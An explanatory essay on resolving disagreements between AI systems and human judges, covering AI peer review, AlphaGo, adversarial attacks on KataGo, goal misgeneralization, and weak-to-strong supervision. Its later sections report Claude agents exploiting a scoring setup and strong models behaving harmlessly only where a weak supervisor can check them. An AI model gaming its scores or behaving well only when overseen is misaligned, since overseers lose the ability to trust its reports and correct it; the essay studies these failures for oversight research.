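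A model might share the answer key's mistakes because it learned from the same faulty textbook as the question's author, or because it saw the published key in training. If a model gives the same unusual wrong answer as the key, memorization is a likely explanation. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions partly to detect memorization. FutureHouse's audit could catch shared mistakes because it covered all 321 questions in its group, not just those a particular model disputed.

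As in medicine, the more accurate a model is, the more its disagreement with the human answer suggests that the answer is wrong. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam when the exam came out. Suppose 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model is equally accurate whether or not the key is right, and it never repeats the key's mistakes. A model with 8% accuracy would then be right in about 1% of its disagreements with the key, and one with 80% accuracy would be right in 38%.

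### Scientists judge criticisms by AI

Peer review has no answer key. If a reviewer objects that a paper's method will fail on certain inputs, only other experts can decide whether the objection is right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which took them 469 hours.

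The human criticisms came from the journals' official first-round reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each worked as an agent that could read the original manuscript, its supplements and its code, and could search the web but not the publisher's sites. Each could give at most five criticisms per paper, with supporting quotes for each one. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated how significant it was, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

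| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Average significance of correct ones (0 to 2) | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms mattered more. Their limit of five criticisms probably helped with this, since human reviewers made about nine each, including minor ones that an AI would have had to leave out.

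The scientists rejected AI criticisms mostly because the AI lacked knowledge of normal practice in a subfield, missed something in a long paper or its supplements, or exaggerated a minor issue. An author therefore has more reason to doubt an AI's claim that a standard method in a small field is invalid than its claim that two numbers in the paper don't match.

About 26% of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. If Kim and colleagues had used the human reviews as an answer key, they would have counted all of these as false alarms. The scientists judged 82% of them correct, about the same as for criticisms that a human had also made, although fewer were highly significant. A human reviewer who doesn't mention a problem may not have considered it, so this is weaker disagreement than two different answers to one question. Agreement among the AI reviewers was also weak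 confirmation. When the researchers paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of the human pairs.

Experts often disagreed with each other too. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and gave the same verdict on correctness for 85.8%. Most of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both called most of the criticisms correct. The published figures imply that both accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. Rejecting a criticism when either expert called it incorrect would eliminate 18% of them, while requiring both to call it incorrect would eliminate only 4%. The two scientists gave the same rating for significance only 60% of the time.

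The AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 points below the best human on correctness, which is less than the 14% of cases on which two scientists disagreed. The gap could still be real, because random differences between judges tend to average out over 82 papers. But the scientists probably knew which criticisms came from an AI, since Kim and colleagues also asked them to compare the AI reviewers with the human ones. If the scientists shared a bias for or against AI, more ratings of the same kind would not correct for it.

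### Who should settle a dispute

A fresh panel of experts who have seen neither answer is the best test of whether competent people would reach the key's answer independently. But the panel's own mistakes can add errors to the key. Suppose a single expert reviews the disputes in the earlier example and picks the right side 90% of the time. The expert sides with the model in 72 of the 80 disputes where the model is right, but also in 18 of the 180 where the key is right. If the key is changed each time, a fifth of the 90 changes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If three experts vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time, and the wrong changes fall from 18 to about five.

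Experts from the same field may share the key author's mistaken belief, and polling more of them won't correct it. A new panel may also miss a decades-old paper that answers the question. If the panelists disagree, the question may have no settled answer, and neither the model nor the key should be called wrong.

A panel that sees the model's argument is less likely to miss such evidence, but the argument may also mislead it. In the DeepMind study, the AI's reasoning and verdicts misled people, while its search results and quotes did not. Panel members should record their own answer first, then look at the model's sources before its conclusion. They should also see the argument for the answer key. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study read the AI's arguments as they judged its criticisms, so they may have accepted some that were persuasive but wrong.

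Seeing the argument helps most when part of it can be tested. One AI reviewer objected that a paper's program could fail when its inputs became too similar, and reported running a small example that crashed. Anyone can check this by repeating the run. Whether the problem undermines the paper is still a matter of judgment, because it depends on how often such inputs occur in real use.

In mathematics, a formal proof checker can replace the panel for part of the work. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI writes out a proof so completely that a computer can check every step. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is or how many experts disagree. Human graders of ordinary written proofs can be much less definite. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of ten research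 problems basically right.

However, a checker only verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes it in Lean and leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could disprove it in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but it would have no bearing on the real conjecture. The same problem would arise if the original question omitted an assumption, because a faithful translation would omit it too.

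Epoch AI took 50 of the formal statements for its benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from an existing Google collection and had an AI write the other 18. Its staff reviewed those 18 but warned that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. If the AI that translates a question into a formal statement misunderstands it in the same way as the AI that answers it, the proof will pass and nobody will see a disagreement.

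Lean also covers only part of what people dispute. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says Epoch did not use Lean for a separate set of open problems, partly because some are hard to express in it today. Questions about hummingbird anatomy or the quality of an experiment are even further from what Lean could check. A model's answer may also be right even if the model fails to produce a formal proof. Where Lean applies, it can reduce a dispute over a proof of hundreds of pages to one over a much shorter statement, but someone who understands both Lean and the original question still has to read that statement.

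## Game-playing AI: an odd winning move, a blind spot and a wrong goal

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. If an expert thinks a program's move is a blunder, the two can settle the dispute by playing on to see who wins, without translating it into formal language.

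### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had traditionally avoided such a move so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. One of the English-language commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The other, the American professional Michael Redmond, called it creative and unique, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said it went against all conventional teaching.

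AlphaGo had predicted that experts would disagree with move 37. The program had first learned from thousands of expert games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to choose any given move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that the estimate for move 37 was 1 in 10,000. The program played it anyway because its later training, in games against versions of itself, had led it to rate the move highly.

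AlphaGo won the game, but one win is weak evidence that move 37 was good. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 80% of the time if the move was good and 60% if it was a mistake. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise their estimate that the move was good only from 50% to 57%. A proper test would start from the position before move 37 and play many games with it and many with a conventional move. It would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Lee's response is stronger evidence. He had every reason to exploit a mistake but couldn't, and he later said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Players have studied the move ever since, and Google DeepMind calls it pivotal.

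A move's rarity is little help in judging whether the human or the AI is right. In the fourth game Lee played a move 78 that Google also put at 1 in 10,000, and he won. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called it the turning point. Later in that game, when AlphaGo was behind, it played some strange moves that lost points. Google was unsure how to judge an odd early move in the fifth game, which AlphaGo won. Its *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says the move looked like a mistake but may have been creative and effective.

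### The groups that KataGo misjudges

KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained a second program only to beat it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human can follow the ring around, count the empty points next to it and see that the ring is in danger. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses both the ring and the game.

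The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateur Go players.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

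KataGo's overall strength is the wrong figure to use for disputes about these rings. Consider an example with invented accuracies. If a strong amateur judges correctly whether a group of stones is safe 90% of the time, and KataGo 99.9%, then by the formula for independent errors, KataGo is wrong in fewer than 1% of their disagreements. But if the amateur judges 95% of rings correctly and KataGo only 5%, KataGo is wrong in 99.7% of their disagreements about rings.

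Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo to analyze their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. Such rings rarely come up unless a player tries to make one. KataGo's training probably hid the problem too. It learned by playing against itself, so both sides misjudged the rings in the same way, neither had a reason to attack one, and there were no resulting losses to correct the error.

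Consulting another Go program would not reliably have helped. People have used the same trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But the attacker plays so badly that it should have won almost no games, so the programs evidently share some of the weakness.

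### How later defenses fared

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this had removed the weakness or only blocked one version of the attack. They trained new attackers against the improved KataGo and tried two defenses of their own. One alternated between attack and retraining for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

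| Defense | Positions examined per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used rings, which differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. The defenses made attacks harder. For instance, the attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no rings. It tricks KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

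An organization that corrects a model on disputed cases may therefore see those disputes disappear while the faulty rule survives. To find out whether the rule has survived, it has to let someone search for new cases of the same kind. That search was feasible here because the fourth attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat.

### Telling a blind spot from a good idea

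During the game, a skeptic could have complained that no good player would play move 37, or build one of KataGo's rings. The best way to tell the two cases apart is to ask for a concrete refutation. Someone who says that a ring is in danger can show the moves that capture it, and KataGo fails to prevent them even at its best. The critics of move 37 had a convention about the fifth line, but no sequence that punished the move. The absence of a refutation is weaker evidence than a refutation, since nobody had publicly refuted KataGo's judgment of rings for three years either.

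Repetition also helps distinguish a flaw from a good move that humans don't understand. Move 37 was one decision in one game, whereas KataGo's failures recur whenever a player builds the right kind of ring. These repeated failures suggest misgeneralization. They are much harder to explain as bad luck or as a deep plan that humans can't follow, because KataGo keeps losing the games.

KataGo's confidence gave no useful warning of its losses. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. After the games, however, these estimates can be checked against the results. If a 99% estimate were accurate, KataGo would lose three games in a row from such positions only once in a million tries. Three such losses to the same trick are therefore enough to show that its estimates can't be trusted on rings. They are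 weak evidence about other positions, because the attacker chose the kind of game.

Giving the program more time is a partial check. KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched longer, so a large difference between its quick and slow estimates would be a reason for suspicion. But it lost most games even when it searched ten million positions per move, so a stable estimate may still be wrong.

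### An agent that ran past the coin

KataGo was at least playing to win, as its developer wanted. A program can also play skillfully for the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an AI agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave nothing.

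In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent apparently learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, jumping over the obstacles as competently as before.

The reward in training could not have prevented this. Compare the intended goal, "reach the coin", with the simpler "reach the end". On every training level:

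reward for reaching the coin = reward for reaching the end = 10

The training method changes the agent only in response to reward, so nothing in it favored one goal over the other. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, no matter how varied their obstacles were. A difference in goals leads to visible disagreement only when the goals call for different actions, so a person watching the training would have approved of nearly every move, and the disagreement rate would have been close to zero.

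It takes surprisingly few such cases to teach an agent the right goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

If levels where the coin isn't at the end are very rare, an agent that ignores the coin loses little average reward, so ordinary training may still leave the wrong goal in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on the level where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory this rules out the problem. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than standard training, but they didn't always find the ideal solution. They also still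 need a source of such levels.

Continuing the game can't settle this kind of dispute by itself, because the agent does reach the end of the level; someone has to say what the goal was. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. That is an error only if the designer cared about the shape, which the training reward didn't specify.

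### Asking a mentor

An agent that could tell when it was in an unfamiliar situation might ask for help before going wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor, which stood in for a human supervisor, was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose the first agent's next action.

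The researchers began with rules that resemble the reject option. The agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability compared with training. With each of the five versions of this rule, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help.

However, the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. This makes sense for an agent whose goal is to go right, because it could get past the coin and had no reason to be uncertain until it reached the wall and the level didn't end. Its uncertainty was about how to pursue its goal, while the mentor disagreed with the goal itself.

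Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a model that learns what normal inputs look like and flags unusual ones. It barely beat the earlier rules when applied to the game's images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of those images, but its requests for help had no visible connection to the coin's position. Asking at random moments worked about as well as this second version and clearly better than the rules based on uncertainty, probably because random requests also came early in the level, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

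To find out what a good rule could achieve, the researchers trained two more on the test levels themselves, which a real developer couldn't do. Both collected far more coins than any of the earlier methods, but they worked differently:

| What the rule could see | Requests when a coin was in view | Requests when no coin was in view |
|---|---|---|
| The game's images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

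The rule with access to the images had learned to trigger questions about coins. The other triggered them near ledges, where the test levels often had coins. This suggests that the agent's internal representation left out the coin altogether. If so, no rule that relies on the agent's own signals could detect that the coin had moved. The evidence is indirect and covers only one small agent and one training method.

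The same four researchers later tested the problem more widely in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 game and robot-simulation environments in which an agent must decide at each step whether to act itself or let an expert act. The agent has no access to the expert during training. They compared 23 methods, and none was the best in more than three environments. Asking the expert for help at random was again among the strongest methods.

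Choosing how often to ask is hard when no expert is available to practice with. Danesh and colleagues therefore rehearsed on the training levels, with a half-trained copy of the agent as the novice and the finished agent as the expert. Methods that used the rehearsal performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, but still did much worse than rules trained directly on the test conditions. Among those rules, the ones given a raw view of the surroundings beat the ones given only the novice's internal state in 15 environments, so the CoinRun result was not limited to one game. However, all the experts were programs. A human expert would be slower and less consistent, and would be annoyed by random requests.

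Late requests for help are a bigger problem outside games. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over control is most useful before an agent commits itself, and may become less useful as side effects build up. An agent that asks for help after deleting the wrong files is in a worse position than one standing at a wall. The study also distinguishes handing over control from asking what the user wants. Asking whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level would have settled the CoinRun dispute, but an agent that doesn't represent the coin can't ask that question.

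### Models that disagree on purpose

A developer can look for that question without relying on the agent by training several models to fit the same training data but differ on new cases, then having a person choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe one version of this method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model could learn to recognize the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would label every training picture correctly. A single picture of a cow in a desert would show which model had learned the right rule.

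DivDis trains one network with two or more sets of outputs, called heads. Each head learns to match the labels on the training pictures. On new pictures without labels, the training also reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers:

I(A, B) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers, *a* from one head and *b* from the other. The result is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could always give the opposite of the other head's answer while relying on exactly the same background. Its answers would then be perfectly predictable from the other head's, so the mutual information would be high.

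A person then labels the few new pictures on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. The person can instead look at a map of which parts of a picture influence each head. If one head responds to the sand and the other to the camel, the person can choose a head without labeling any pictures.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The test set also included the other combinations, and the score was each method's accuracy on its worst combination. DivDis scored 82.4%, using 16 labels to choose between two heads. An ordinary pair of separately trained models scored 34.8%, and letting a person choose the better of the two raised that only to 36.0%. Both models had presumably learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice. DivDis is a practical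 answer to the problem of several models making the same mistake, because it trains its heads to differ.

DivDis still needs unlabeled examples on which the competing rules give different answers, and the right rule has to be among those it finds. On a set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the worst group was only 55.0%, while a rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels for each group. The person must also be able to answer the question the models disagree about, which is easy when the task is telling cows from camels.

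The same approach may work for agents. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the usual levels, then kept learning without reward on levels where the coin was elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin.

### Teaching experts what the model knows

A person who lacks the relevant knowledge may reject the better of two answers, as the early critics of move 37 did. One remedy is to teach them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, had learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that were unusual in human play and kept only those that another network could learn from examples.

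Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of positions that illustrated these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

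All four grandmasters improved on positions they hadn't seen, so they had learned more than a list of moves. But judging from the percentages, each test probably had only about 12 to 16 positions, and the fourth grandmaster may have gotten just one more right. No control group took the tests without studying AlphaZero's moves, so practice or easier positions could account for some of the gains.

A more serious limitation is that a move counted as "correct" if AlphaZero would have chosen it. The scores show that experts can learn to agree with a program, which would also happen if the program were wrong. If KataGo's developers taught professionals its evaluation of rings in the same way, the professionals' scores would rise and their disagreements with KataGo would disappear, but they would lose games they used to win. Teaching is a fair way to resolve a dispute only if the experts can afterward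 check the new idea independently of the program, for example by playing it against strong opponents who know how to attack it.

The same caution applies when researchers use a program to measure what people have learned from it. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point on the board at the end. In games KataGo played against itself, the measure stayed stable as the number of positions it examined varied from 20 to 200. This suggests that random noise in the predictions has little effect on the measure. But the test could not reveal an error about rings, because such errors persist in much longer searches and both sides in those games would share them.

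## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

The grandmasters learned from a stronger player. Developers may face the opposite situation, where people have to train a system that is better at the task than they are. Some of the people's labels will be wrong, and the system may copy those mistakes or learn to disagree with them. To study this now, researchers train a large model on labels from a smaller one, which stands in for the people. They know the correct answers but keep them out of the larger model's training. This setup is called weak-to-strong training.

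### A small model in the human's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first experiments of this kind at OpenAI:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This model is the supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

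They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%.

The largest student was GPT-4, and the smallest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

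| Task | Gap recovered by training on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling (predicting which chatbot answer people prefer) | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

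Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model has already learned a great deal from its general training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. They also point out that this may make the results too optimistic, because GPT-4's training data probably included human discussions of many of these tasks, whereas no text would contain knowledge that people don't have.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

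Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. If it is 100%, the student has exactly the supervisor's accuracy and has gained nothing. If it is lower, the gain depends on where they disagree. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right:

| Student | Agrees when supervisor is right (700) | Agrees when supervisor is wrong (300) | Agreement | Student's accuracy |
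|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies many mistakes | 665 | 180 | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Copies fewer mistakes | 665 | 90 | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Rejects more correct answers | 575 | 180 | 75.5% | 69.5% |

The last two students agree with the supervisor equally often, but one is much better than the supervisor and the other slightly worse.

High agreement can still prove that the student is copying its supervisor's mistakes. The first student and its supervisor agree on 84.5% of the questions but can both be right on at most 70%, so they must share mistakes on at least 14.5%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

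To reduce copying, they added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the supervisor's label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own best guess)

The weight α increases early in training. If the supervisor's label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a 90% probability, the first term pushes the student toward "no" and the second pushes it toward "yes". On the language tasks, agreement between student and supervisor fell, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

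The second term strengthens any confident prediction, including a false one. KataGo predicted a win with near certainty in games where it was about to lose a ring of stones, and this kind of training would probably have made that prediction more confident.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even without the confidence loss. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas nobody had trained GPT-4 to predict a small model's mistakes.

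Longer training also increases copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every label once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) derives a similar result for a simplified network, in which stopping early is crucial when weak labels are plentiful.

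### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions, the student's disagreement with its supervisor sets a minimum on how much it has improved. Their result covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. Error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth. Misfit is the average squared difference between the predictions of the trained student and those of its supervisor. The theorem states:

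student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

A small example shows why this can happen. Two molecules both have a true value of 2, and the supervisor predicts 3 for one and 2 for the other. The student represents both molecules identically, so it has to give them the same prediction, and the closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 2.5 for both. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The student's misfit to the supervisor's labels is 0.25, and its error against the true values is also 0.25, which is lower than the supervisor's because the student could not fully reproduce the supervisor's mistake.

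The general proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and the models available to the student form a region. The truth lies inside the region, and the supervisor usually lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already as close as it can get. When the angle is 90 degrees, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth equals the student's squared distance from the supervisor plus the student's squared distance from the truth, by Pythagoras's theorem. When the angle is larger, the supervisor is even further from the truth.

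Calculating the misfit requires only the two models' predictions, so a developer could in principle establish a minimum improvement without knowing any correct answers. A disagreement doesn't normally show which side is wrong, but the assumptions here imply that the student is more accurate overall.

### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption is that the truth is among the models the student can learn. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth, but even a small approximation error weakens the guarantee considerably. If the best model the student can learn has an error of 0.01, the inequalities in their proof raise the limit in the example from 0.18 to about 0.42. This is above the supervisor's error of 0.30, so the proof no longer guarantees that the student will improve on the supervisor, although it may still do so.

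The simple limit failed on real data. The researchers trained students on three sets of molecular measurements, with eight supervisors for each set. In all 24 combinations, the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In five of them, the misfit was larger than the supervisor's error, which would be impossible if the assumptions held. The limits were still useful for ranking students, since the student with the lowest limit was also the most accurate on two of the three sets. However, this ranking requires correct answers, because a developer needs the supervisor's true error to calculate the limits.

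The second assumption is that the student's set of available models is convex, meaning that if two models are available, so is any weighted average of their predictions. In the geometric proof, this guarantees that the student can take the small step toward the truth. The assumption holds when training adjusts only a network's final layer and that layer computes weighted sums. It generally fails when training changes the whole network, as in the OpenAI experiments. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets on artificial data, and the improvement still matched the misfit closely.

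A more basic condition is that the student is the stronger model. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both networks much less data for their initial training, because the smaller network then learned more useful features. The misfit therefore measures how much the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's, but a developer needs other evidence to know whether the student's are more accurate.

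Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to classification, where a model gives each possible answer a probability. They measure error by cross-entropy, which for a known correct answer is −log of the probability the model gave it. For a yes/no question on which the student gives "yes" a probability of *p* and the supervisor gives it *q*, the misfit is the average of:

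*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

Ordinary training uses the supervisor's probability as *p*, but the proof requires the student's. The student must also average the predictions of *k* models, because the probabilities from single models usually don't form a convex set. The guarantee then holds up to an extra error term proportional to 1/√*k*, so using four times as many models halves that term.

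This guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 51% on nine yes/no questions and 1% on a tenth. It is right 90% of the time, but its average cross-entropy is 1.07. A student that gave the correct answer a probability of 49% on every question would have a lower cross-entropy, 0.71, but would get every question wrong.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their method with GPT-2 as the supervisor and larger versions of GPT-2 as students. On four language datasets, larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. But the improvement was smaller than the disagreement, mainly because even students trained on correct answers could not fit those answers perfectly. The two matched more closely when the researchers measured improvement against the best such student's answers instead of the correct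 ones. This measures how close a student gets to the best it can do, which may still be wrong on some questions.

### When weak labels make a strong model worse

PGR can be positive even when training makes the student worse, because it compares the student with its supervisor and ignores how good the student was before training. Suppose the student's accuracy is 80% before training, its supervisor's is 70%, and the ceiling is 90%. If training on the supervisor's labels lowers the student's accuracy to 76%, the PGR is still 30%.

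Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found losses of this kind. Three of their smallest supervisors were less accurate than the student on some tasks, and training on their labels made the student worse. The main analysis excluded these supervisors. In the remaining 12 pairs of models, the supervisor, which had trained on the task, was 79.2% accurate on average, and the student improved from 75.1% to 82.5%. People supervising a system that is already better than they are would be more like the three excluded supervisors.

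More labels may not solve the problem. In the statistical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels does not reliably converge on the truth as the data grow, because the supervisor's bias remains. One possible remedy is to ignore the supervisor on questions the student can already answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to recognize those questions. A classifier trained on only one set of science questions also worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. This method resembles learned deferral, except that the cases the model can't handle go to a weaker supervisor.

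A recent result shows how hard it is to trust a high PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 23% on a chat dataset, using two small open models. Claude agents then worked for five more days, costing about $18,000, and reached 97%. But Anthropic reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could also submit their methods to an evaluation server as they worked. Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, so nobody could run the same search or check its result on tasks where people can't supply them.

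### Errors the supervisor cannot catch

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, tested whether strong models behave well on what their supervisor knows and badly on what it doesn't. Each test item was a request with two replies, and the model had to pick the harmless one. The researchers counted a supervisor or a strong model as knowing an item if, after training on correct labels, it gave the harmless reply a probability of at least 75%.

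The researchers trained one student only on the supervisor's labels and another with an additional, conflicting aim. In one version of the experiment, training rewarded the second student for harmful choices. In the other, it also learned from examples of helpful replies, since being helpful can conflict with being harmless. The researchers then selected the items that the first student got right and the second got wrong. Their "deception score" is the share of those items that the strong model could answer correctly and the supervisor could not. If 60 of 200 selected items met this condition, the score would be 0.30.

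In the first set of experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Training an intermediate model first and having it label the strong model's data lowered the scores somewhat. Removing the supervisor's wrong and uncertain labels did not solve the problem.

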